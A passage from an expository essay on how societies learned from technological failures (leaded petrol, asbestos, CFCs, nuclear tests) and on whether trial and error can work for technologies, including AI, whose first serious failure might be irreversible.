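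Reducing the lead in petrol then produced evidence that nobody could have collected while exposure was rising. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 percent, closely following the amount of lead in petrol. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a child psychiatrist, and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests. A doctor cannot detect a four-point loss by looking at one child. Harm like this shows up only when researchers compare large groups, and critics can always suggest some other difference between the groups. Needleman's critics did so for years, but later studies in several countries supported his main finding.

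In 1986 Japan became the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, according to Our World in Data. The United Nations Environment Programme counted 117 countries still using it in 2002, when a campaign to end its use began. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped within four years, so the change could be fast once governments had help and a supply of unleaded fuel. The change also met opposition, and in 2010 Innospec, a leading maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to win sales.

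Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, used up its stocks in July 2021, nearly a century after doctors first warned about the fuel (Kannampilly, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, 2021). Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. UNEP estimates that the phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021). That estimate comes from a model rather than a count of patients, so it could be well off, but even a tenth of it would mean 120,000 deaths a year from an additive that had substitutes from the start.

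### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and insulates well. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was harming workers' health and that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among workers at one textile factory.

The British government commissioned a proper survey more than 20 years later. It found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos workers examined. None of those with less than four years in the job had the disease, but two-thirds of those with at least 20 years did, so a survey of recent recruits would have missed it. Parliament approved dust controls in 1931, but they covered only factories that processed asbestos, not the shipyards and building sites where far more people cut and fitted it.

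The asbestos rules were meant to prevent lung scarring, but asbestos also causes two diseases that take longer to appear, lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving asbestos workers had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Turner & Newall, the company whose workers he had studied, tried to stop him from publishing. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, nearly all in people who had worked with asbestos or lived near the mines. Some had been exposed only as children.

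Mesothelioma is easier to trace than the effects of lead because it is very rare without asbestos exposure, so a few dozen cases were enough to reveal the cause. But it typically appears 30 to 50 years after exposure, and by 1960 the world was using about 2 million tonnes of asbestos a year. Use then more than doubled before it peaked.

Britain banned the last common type of asbestos in 1999, a century after Deane's report, and the European Union's ban took full effect in 2005. The EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. In 2024, the United States banned the last type it still imported. Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil have continued to mine it.

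In Britain, mesothelioma killed 153 people in 1968 and about 2,200 in 2023, long after the country had stopped using asbestos. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to asbestos exposure at work. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was already plausible, would have prevented about 34,000 of the 52,600 cases of disease expected by 2030.

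### The ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who led the work on leaded petrol, also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs made refrigerators safer because they were neither toxic nor flammable. Earlier models used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, which sometimes leaked and poisoned whole families. CFCs were also so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere broke them down.

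In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out where they went. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone, the form of oxygen that shields the surface from that same light, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is left unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle many thousands of times. In his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* (1995), Rowland recalled sending an early copy of the paper to Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in Stockholm, who invited him to lecture on it there that April. Crutzen had already shown that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar cycle, and researchers had been studying the danger from the exhaust of planned supersonic airliners, so the right specialists were ready to check the idea.

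Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss from CFCs, but the United States, Sweden, Canada and Norway banned them from most spray cans within a few years, since other propellants were available. Their use in refrigeration and foam kept growing, and world production stayed at around 1 million tons a year from 1974 to 1990. This did not solve the problem, but production would have almost tripled in those 16 years if it had grown 7 percent a year.

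Further controls stalled in the early 1980s. Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* describes strong resistance from DuPont, the largest producer, and from the Reagan administration, whose first EPA head dismissed ozone depletion as another environmental scare. In 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, led by Joseph Farman, reported that ozone over their station in October had fallen to little more than half its level in the early 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded the low values too, but software flagged them as possible errors and researchers were still checking them.

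The 1974 theory had not predicted this ozone hole. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, explains that chemists expected most of the damage higher up, because lower down nearly all the chlorine is bound in two compounds that do not react with ozone or, as gases, with each other. During the Antarctic winter, however, temperatures fall below about −80 °C and icy particles form. The two compounds react with each other on these particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into atoms, which destroy nearly all the ozone at those heights within weeks.

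In these conditions the rate of ozone destruction depends on the square of the amount of active chlorine, because two ClO molecules have to meet. Crutzen calculated that six times the natural amount of chlorine destroys ozone 36 times as fast. While chlorine was growing by 4 percent a year, the loss grew by about 8 percent a year. A straight-line projection from the early, barely measurable losses would have badly underestimated the later ones.

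Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had finished establishing what caused the ozone hole. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996, and gave developing countries more time and a fund to help pay for the change. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs. One of them, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes, so a global ban threatened it much less than the loss of leaded gasoline threatened Ethyl. Every country has since ratified the treaty.

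CFCs last for decades in the air, so the damage continued after the ban. The largest ozone hole on record came in 2000, 13 years after the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 international assessment's projection that, if countries keep to their policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances over the Antarctic have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared.

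The ozone hole varies a lot with the weather. It was unusually small in 2025, but a strong ring of winds around the pole made the 2026 hole the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). It reached 10.5 million square miles, and a NASA researcher estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 levels. The scientists still considered recovery on track, though they now expected it by the 2070s.

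### How much of this was luck

CFCs are the encouraging case in this group, but people had used them for more than 40 years before anyone asked what they did to ozone. In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), reprinted in Crutzen and Brauch's *Paul J. Crutzen* (2016), Crutzen argued that the outcome could easily have been much worse and concluded that "we have been extremely lucky". Bromine is chemically similar to chlorine but, atom for atom, almost a hundred times as dangerous to ozone, because it doesn't need icy particles to become active. If the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists had the knowledge to identify the problem or the instruments to measure it.

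Manufacturers preferred chlorine to bromine because it is cheaper and more abundant, and because its compounds suited refrigerators better. None of these reasons had anything to do with ozone. Companies did make some bromine compounds, called halons, for fire extinguishers, and the Montreal Protocol restricted those as well.

Crutzen also credited the British team's persistence. The team had measured Antarctic ozone since the late 1950s and for most of that time found nothing alarming, so a funding body could easily have cut the programme. He advised continued monitoring of the stratosphere, but Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

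### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected similar histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, had 14 case studies, including asbestos and CFCs. The second, in 2013, added leaded petrol and many others. The reports recommend monitoring over the long term, deliberately searching for gaps in the science, and acting before proof is complete when the possible harm is serious.

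One objection is that the agency chose its cases because the warnings had proved right, much as Gates chose technologies that had turned out well. Suppose that scientists issue 100 warnings and ten turn out to be correct. A book about those ten would make every warning look wise, but a government that acted on all 100 would have restricted 90 harmless products, and the book would leave out the resulting losses.

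In the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to answer this by collecting 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a supposed danger and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary. They found four: the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to a maize disease. In many of the other cases the risk was real or scientists had not settled whether it was, and in some the government had never acted.

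The count shows that critics had claimed far more false alarms than they could support, but not that only 4 or 5 percent of warnings are false. The 88 cases were not a sample of all warnings. They excluded alarms that governments ignored, which may have been the ones officials found least convincing. The unsettled cases could also turn out to be either real hazards or false alarms. Hansen and Tickner were writing for a report that favoured precaution, though critics of regulation had chosen the original list.

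The selection problem weakens the reports' conclusions about cases like Henderson's in 1925, when he had a plausible argument but no data on the public. Neither volume covers the forgotten warnings of his day as thoroughly as the famous ones, so we can't tell from them how often an argument like his deserves action. The problem doesn't affect the finding that delay did damage once there was good evidence of harm, as with asbestos after 1960.

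## When the first serious failure cannot be undone

By 1960 nobody could save the workers who had already breathed a fatal dose of asbestos, but governments could use what doctors had learned from them to protect younger workers. Some technologies might fail so badly that there would be nobody left to protect. The argument against relying on trial and error for such technologies has four premises:

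1. People have made technologies safer mainly by learning from failures.
2. Learning from a failure takes survivors who can act on what they learn.
3. Some technologies could fail in a way that leaves no such survivors.
4. For those technologies, a record without disaster gives little assurance about the future.

If all four are true, people have to foresee and prevent the fatal failure before anything like it has happened. Bostrom drew this conclusion in 2002. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord likewise wrote that existential risks call for foresight because they allow no second chances. The writers Joe Carlsmith and Eliezer Yudkowsky have applied the argument to AI.

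The premise about learning from failures holds only if it includes failures in tests. Bache's team learned why boilers burst by blowing them up in a quarry, and testing a Comet in a water tank could have revealed its weakness before anyone boarded one. Even when a technology must never fail in use, it may be possible to let some of its parts fail safely in a laboratory.

Survivors don't always act on what they know. In Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), Ord said that humanity mostly learns through trial and error, but that this works only while people can still feel the harm. He did not think Covid-19 could plausibly threaten humanity's survival, but countries that had gone decades without a severe pandemic were still unprepared for it.

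People also learn how to learn. They form habits, such as reporting near misses, that help with new problems. Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, argues that existential risk blocks this kind of learning too, because the habits normally come from particular trials and errors. That seems too strong, since some of the habits people have formed by dealing with other hazards should carry over. But nobody could test whether they had carried over by waiting for an existential catastrophe.

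### Irreversible for whom

Bostrom sorts risks by whether they affect one person, a local group or all of humanity, and by whether those affected could recover. He calls a risk "terminal" if it would destroy its targets or permanently cripple them. A fatal car crash is terminal for the driver, and genocide is terminal for a people. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities it hit, but Bostrom does not count it as an existential risk because the rest of humanity could carry on.

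Trial and error can still make a technology safer when an accident does irreversible harm. Almost every accident that led to a safety rule was irreversible for somebody. The lifeboat rules that followed the sinking of the Titanic came too late for the people who drowned, but they helped passengers on other ships. Trial and error fails completely only when the harm reaches everyone who could have benefited from the lesson.

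Burton doubts that the line between terminal and survivable disasters is that sharp. Researchers on existential risk often repeat the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 percent of people, because the remaining 1 percent could rebuild. The two wars differ less as chances to learn from failure, because survivors of the lesser one might know exactly what had gone wrong but have no laboratories, factories or governments with which to fix it.

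Burton also objects that sorting catastrophes into types encourages people to think of each as a single event that either happens or doesn't, when most would be processes that someone might interrupt. The damage to the ozone layer was such a process, and governments acted partway through it. A catastrophe that takes decades leaves more time for correction than one that takes an afternoon, even if both would end equally badly.

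### How many failures people can afford

Suppose people need N failures to make a technology safe, and each failure has a chance f of being terminal for humanity. Their chance of surviving all N failures is (1 − f)^N, which shrinks as N grows.

| Failures needed | f = 0.1% | f = 1% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 98% | 81% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 0.5% |

Two crashes were enough to reveal the Comet's weakness, while more than 150 steamboat boilers exploded on the western rivers before Congress passed an effective law. Both technologies had an f of zero, since no boiler or airliner could end humanity, so people could survive as many failures as it took to learn how to prevent them. With an f of even 1 percent, that many boiler explosions would probably have ended humanity.

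When the total risk is small, it is roughly N times f, so halving either number roughly halves the risk. Engineers reduce f by containing failures, for instance by testing in isolation. They reduce N by learning more from each failure, or by learning from near misses and experiments instead.

Irreversibility therefore matters only together with likelihood. If f were one in a billion, ten failures would carry a risk of one in 100 million, and most people would accept that for a useful technology. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the general rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors already follow this rule when they investigate many healthy people with chest pain, because missing one heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

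Price suggests commercial flying as a benchmark. With roughly 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the species. The flying risk is measured per flight, but he doesn't specify whether the limit for AI applies to each system, each year or each decision to release a system.

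People are also poor at estimating the risk of something that has never happened. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, so the engineers were much closer. Estimates of the extreme risks of AI also vary widely. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites research in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. In the table, raising f by a factor of 100 lowers the chance of surviving ten failures from 99 percent to 35 percent.

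The model assumes that every failure is equally dangerous, but early versions of a technology are usually weaker and fail more mildly. Suppose the first five failures can't be terminal and each of the next five has a 20 percent chance of being terminal. The chance of surviving all ten is 33 percent, almost the same as with a steady 10 percent risk per failure. But halfway through, people would have seen five failures, none of them terminal, and many would have concluded that the technology was safe.

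### "We have always coped"

A record without terminal failures is evidence that a technology is safe. Suppose each failure has either no chance or a 10 percent chance of being terminal, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. People then live through ten failures. Their survival was certain if the technology was safe and had a 35 percent chance if it was dangerous. By Bayes' rule, their confidence that it is safe should rise from 50 percent to 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 74 percent.

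Someone worried about survivorship bias will object that only survivors can do this calculation, so the record is not evidence and confidence should stay at 50 percent. Bostrom similarly argues that even if life dies out early on nearly all Earth-like planets, intelligent beings will always find themselves on a planet where it survived, so its survival so far is no reason to expect it to continue.

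The philosopher John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds that he is still alive. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that survivorship bias doesn't distort the historical record of catastrophes.

The two sides disagree about whether the evidence is that some observers exist or that this particular planet survived. If there are enough planets, some observers will survive whether the typical risk is high or low, so their existence is not evidence about the risk. This particular planet's survival is more likely if the risk is low, so it is evidence of low risk. Bostrom's version of the first view needs a very large number of planets, as he acknowledges. He also rejects the best-known argument of this type, the Doomsday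 argument, as applied to humanity's actual situation. According to that argument, humanity will probably end fairly soon, because otherwise people alive today would be unusually early among all the humans who will ever live.

For new technologies the dispute matters less than it might seem, because their records are too short to prove much either way. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war between great powers. The chance of that would have been 45 percent if the risk were 1 percent a year, and 92 percent if it were 0.1 percent. Even without correcting for survivorship, the record is only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

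Bostrom notes that humans have survived natural disasters for hundreds of thousands of years, so such a disaster seems unlikely to wipe us out in the next century or two. But that record covers only the hazards that existed during that time.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), disputes another version of "we have always coped", the argument that if a simple way of destroying the world existed, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. People have argued, for example, that nothing like ice-nine, the ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches, can exist because it would already have formed by chance. Nielsen replies that water molecules can arrange themselves in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a tiny fraction, but someone who understood water deeply would know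 where to look. He thinks people usually find dangerous weapons this way, by using new knowledge to direct a search. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, yet he was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen regards it as an open question whether an easy superweapon exists.

People can partly get around this problem by studying near misses. Ord describes one from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, so its crew didn't know whether war had begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered them to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines sent to Cuba, their agreement would have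 been enough. But the commander of the whole flotilla, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused to agree.

Ord thinks that firing the torpedo would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war. The story relies heavily on one crew member's later recollection, and other veterans have disputed parts of it. Even if every detail is right, nobody can say whether the chance of a launch that day was one in two or one in 50. The incident is still a reason not to count 1962 as a year in which the safeguards worked, because one safeguard on B-59 depended on a particular officer being aboard.

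### Adopting now or waiting

If people can't rely on surviving their mistakes, they might wait until they know more. Waiting has a downside, and economists have worked out when it is still worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a choice between preserving a natural area and developing it irreversibly. Preserving the area for now has extra value if people may later learn how much the area is worth. They called this quasi-option value, though most people call it option value.

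A choice about a new technology works the same way. Suppose a country can't withdraw a technology once it has adopted it. The technology brings a benefit of 10 in the first decade. In the second decade, it has a 90 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 10 percent chance of doing harm of 300, so the expected net benefit for that decade is 90 − 30 = 60. The table compares five policies.

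| Policy in the first decade | Expected result over both decades |
|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere | 70 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 60 |
| Wait while research reveals whether the technology is harmful | 90 |
| Try it in a tenth of the country; any harm stays there | 88 |
| Try it in a tenth of the country; any harm spreads everywhere | 61 |

If people learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble ten years later and have lost a benefit of 10, so they should adopt the technology at once. If research during the wait settles whether the technology is safe, they can adopt it only if it is, which raises the expected result from 60 to 90. The difference of 30 is the option value, and it makes waiting the better policy.

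Irreversibility alone doesn't justify waiting. If the benefit in the first decade were 40 instead of 10, adopting everywhere would be worth 100, more than waiting for research. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the original paper against a critic who had confused option value, which is never negative in this model, with the overall advantage of waiting, which can be negative. The OECD advises that option value applies only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

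Of the two small trials, the one whose harm stays local is almost as good as research. In the other, the harm spreads everywhere, so the country runs the whole risk for a tenth of the early benefit, which is worse than adopting the technology outright. A small trial of a technology that could end humanity is safe only if keeping the trial small also limits the damage.

A larger possible harm also changes the ranking. If it were 3,000 instead of 300, adopting everywhere would have an expected result of −200, which is worse than never adopting the technology. Waiting for research would still have an expected result of 90.

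### Whether waiting teaches anything

Fisher and Hanemann thought that people could usually learn about the harm without causing it. Biologists, for example, can look for medicines in a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Their counterexample was oil off the California coast, where companies had to drill exploratory wells to find out how much was there. When people can learn only by going ahead, they have more reason to do so on at least a small scale.

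Economists have had the same disagreement about AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can each use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be very harmful, and if it does, some of the industries using it can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. In the paper's example, they start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By the paper's formula, their estimate falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40.

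The best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the industries where the harm would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows. In the example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, its spread to every industry should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 percent, the spread should take almost 60.

In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly when the damage it could do exceeds what it produces. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. The other is that faster growth makes the distant future a larger share of the total benefit, so a delay at the start gives up relatively little. When the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, a better technology should spread faster.

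Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

All of this depends on the paper's assumption that people learn just as quickly when nobody uses the technology as when everyone does. The paper defends this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. The history of CFCs only partly supports this, because chemists foresaw a danger to the ozone layer but not the Antarctic ozone hole.

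*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2024), reversed the assumption. In his model a regulator discovers harm only through use, and wider use makes discovery more likely. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and has a 35 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 in each period. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would refuse it, because the expected net benefit per period, 1 − 0.35 × 3, is slightly below zero.

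With learning, the answer depends on whether people can switch back. If they can, adopting the technology everywhere reveals the truth after one period, and the good outcome is valuable enough to bring the expected total to +0.60. If they can't, the total falls to −0.10, because a harmful technology goes on doing damage. Adopting it in only half the places brings the total back up to +0.10. (These totals count both periods equally.)

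Gans compares each case with one where nobody learns anything. An optimist here is a regulator who would adopt the technology on present evidence, and a pessimist is one who would not.

| How people learn | Users can switch back | Users can't switch back |
|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In laboratories | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

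Different harms fall under different rows of the table. Gans thinks laboratory results are most reliable when the thing being studied behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. They are less reliable when people react to the technology. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change how millions of people behave. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommended running small experiments while the damage can still be limited, rather than pausing development.

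That advice suits the harms he mainly had in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, but it doesn't extend to a terminal failure. His model assumes that the regulator survives into the second period, and the case for speed depends entirely on how the regulator then responds to bad news. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner also survives the disaster, and they note that the form of damage they assume may not suit extinction. So the two models disagree about how fast to adopt a technology when people could survive its failure. If nobody could survive the failure, nobody could learn from it, and people could learn about the danger only from research, contained trials and near misses.

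Scientists and companies are often the first to know about a technology's dangers, but regulators may not hear about them. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that scientists and companies often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, which gives them little reason to report their beliefs honestly. A company may withhold bad news if it expects a long delay to follow. Waiting has option value only if the people who could use the information receive it.

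### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies were already too reluctant to take risks. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he criticised what he called "trial without error", the demand that people show that something is safe before trying it. Nobody can know how a new thing will turn out without trying it, so a society that took the demand literally could do nothing new.

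Going without a new technology is also dangerous, because the old hazards remain. Before CFCs, leaking refrigerators poisoned whole families. If governments in 1928 had insisted on proof that the new refrigerants could never do harm anywhere, more families would have died while chemists looked for an effect on the ozone layer, which they did not yet know enough to find. In the worked example about waiting, a first decade without the technology means losing 10 units, and for a medicine or a safer machine that loss would include lives.

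*Risk and Culture* (1982), by Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, argues that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people have no experience with it. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that humans had survived largely by learning to cope with many kinds of trouble, and would have done worse trying to live under narrowly controlled conditions. They also thought that a society becomes richer and more skilled as it tries more things, which helps it recover from dangers nobody foresaw.

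Wildavsky's argument for trial and error is a good one for most technologies, and it explains why a general rule of waiting for proof of safety would kill people. But it assumes that society can recover from its errors. A society can't become more resilient through an error that destroys it, and each additional trial that could do so adds to the risk. His reasoning supports repeated trials with refrigerators, but it would have been poor advice for the first atomic test, which physicists approved only after calculating that it would not ignite the atmosphere.

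His supporters could answer that nobody knows in advance which few trials should be forbidden. Officials get blamed for disasters but rarely for inventions that never appear, so they have a reason to forbid too many. That is a fair worry, though Hansen and Tickner confirmed far fewer regulatory false alarms than critics had claimed. Those cases mostly concerned ordinary products, where experience could eventually show whether the alarm had been false. With a terminal risk, a government that prevented the disaster might never be able to prove that it would otherwise have happened.

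Bostrom partly agrees with Wildavsky. By Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt to technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would lose most of its potential. He proposes changing the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the most dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. For example, better monitoring of disease outbreaks should come before tools that make it easier to build viruses.

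To do this, people have to tell the dangerous technologies from the protective ones while both are young, when the control dilemma makes that hardest. Somebody also has to pay for the protection, since markets supply too little of it. Nielsen has suggested looking into a tax on the dangers of AI, similar to a carbon tax, but notes it would be hard to design because the same systems may also bring large benefits their makers can't charge for.

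## Cases where a first failure had to be prevented

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to work out whether setting it off might burn up the atmosphere. If they wrongly concluded that it wouldn't, nobody would be left to correct the mistake, so they had to settle the question by calculation. People landing a spacecraft or defending a country have also had only one attempt, though with less at stake. They could not practise the real thing either, so they relied on theory, tests under different conditions, and whatever they could try in stages.

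### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

At a small meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat from an atomic bomb might make light nuclei in the air fuse together. The bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but fusion releases energy too. If that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread around the world. Air is mostly nitrogen, so the main worry was collisions between nitrogen nuclei.

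Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became scientific director of the bomb project, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about the risk. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that the two men concluded they needed more experiments to be sure. But according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they continued the project because Germany might be building a bomb too, and tried to work out the risk as they went.

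Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the project's theorists, checked Teller's calculation and found unjustified assumptions. He later said he had not believed in the danger "from the first minute". According to a popular story, the scientists went ahead because they had put the chance of destroying the world below three in a million. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who said she had interviewed Compton. Bethe called the story nonsense because he thought ignition was impossible, not just unlikely. Teller was less absolute, saying in an interview for Web of Stories that later work had improved "our assurance of one in a million" to one in many trillions.

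Neither figure seems to come from a calculation. The calculation the physicists are known to have made was of a balance of energy. Its fullest surviving version is a secret report that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote in 1946, a year after the first test.

Very hot air gains energy when its nuclei fuse. It also loses energy, because electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape through the surrounding air. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, a fusion reaction will die out however it starts. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor".

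Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) assumed that any two nuclei would fuse if they hit each other hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion. It also assumed that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the most energetic outcome considered plausible. Even then, the safety factor, the ratio of the rate of energy loss to the rate of energy production, never fell below about 1.6.

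That margin applied only to air at more than 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats air to a few million degrees, and at lower temperatures the energy losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. The hot region would also have to be more than 50 metres in radius, or the particles produced by fusion would escape with their energy. Heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would take the energy released by splitting every atom in more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. The first test, Trinity, split about one kilogram of plutonium.

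Nearly all the people who checked this work belonged to the same secret programme. Officials also hired the physicist Gregory Breit to make sure a bomb's effects would not spread beyond its target, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation. Outsiders had little information. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics who had heard about a planned underwater test, wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to someone outside the field. The 1946 report ended with a call for more research, because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

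As bombs grew from Trinity's 20 kilotons to many megatons, the earlier safety margins became less reassuring, and in the 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the young scientists the purpose of the measurements they were taking. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much heavy hydrogen as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

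Bethe was therefore right by a very wide margin, but the best evidence came after the test. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first explosion had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because in July the scientists had extrapolated further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. James Conant, a chemist who helped run the wartime project, had no such reason, and when the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

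### The calculation that was wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the designers had allowed for that. But fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which the designers had thought would play no part. This produced more tritium and left a spare neutron to carry on the reaction. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people suffered serious exposure and that the number of deaths is disputed.

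Bravo's designers were as able as the people who had worked on the nitrogen problem and had several more years of research to draw on, yet they underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of 2.5. An error that large could have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 in the nitrogen calculation, if that had been the atmosphere's only protection.

The 1946 report calculated an upper limit, using the most dangerous value for every uncertain quantity, whereas Bravo's designers estimated the most likely yield and left out a reaction they thought didn't matter. If they had also calculated a worst case in which all the lithium reacted, they would have had grounds to clear a much larger area. The government greatly enlarged the danger zone for the remaining tests that spring.

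A worst-case calculation can still be wrong if it leaves something out. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way they had not considered. They could still be fairly confident because few reactions were involved and the physics of electrical repulsion between nuclei was well understood. Bravo showed that a team of experts can easily be confident about the wrong list of reactions.

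### Spacecraft that nobody can reach

Spacecraft engineers usually have excellent theory, since the laws of motion and chemistry are the same on the way to Mars as on Earth. Their difficulty is that they can't reach the spacecraft to repair it.

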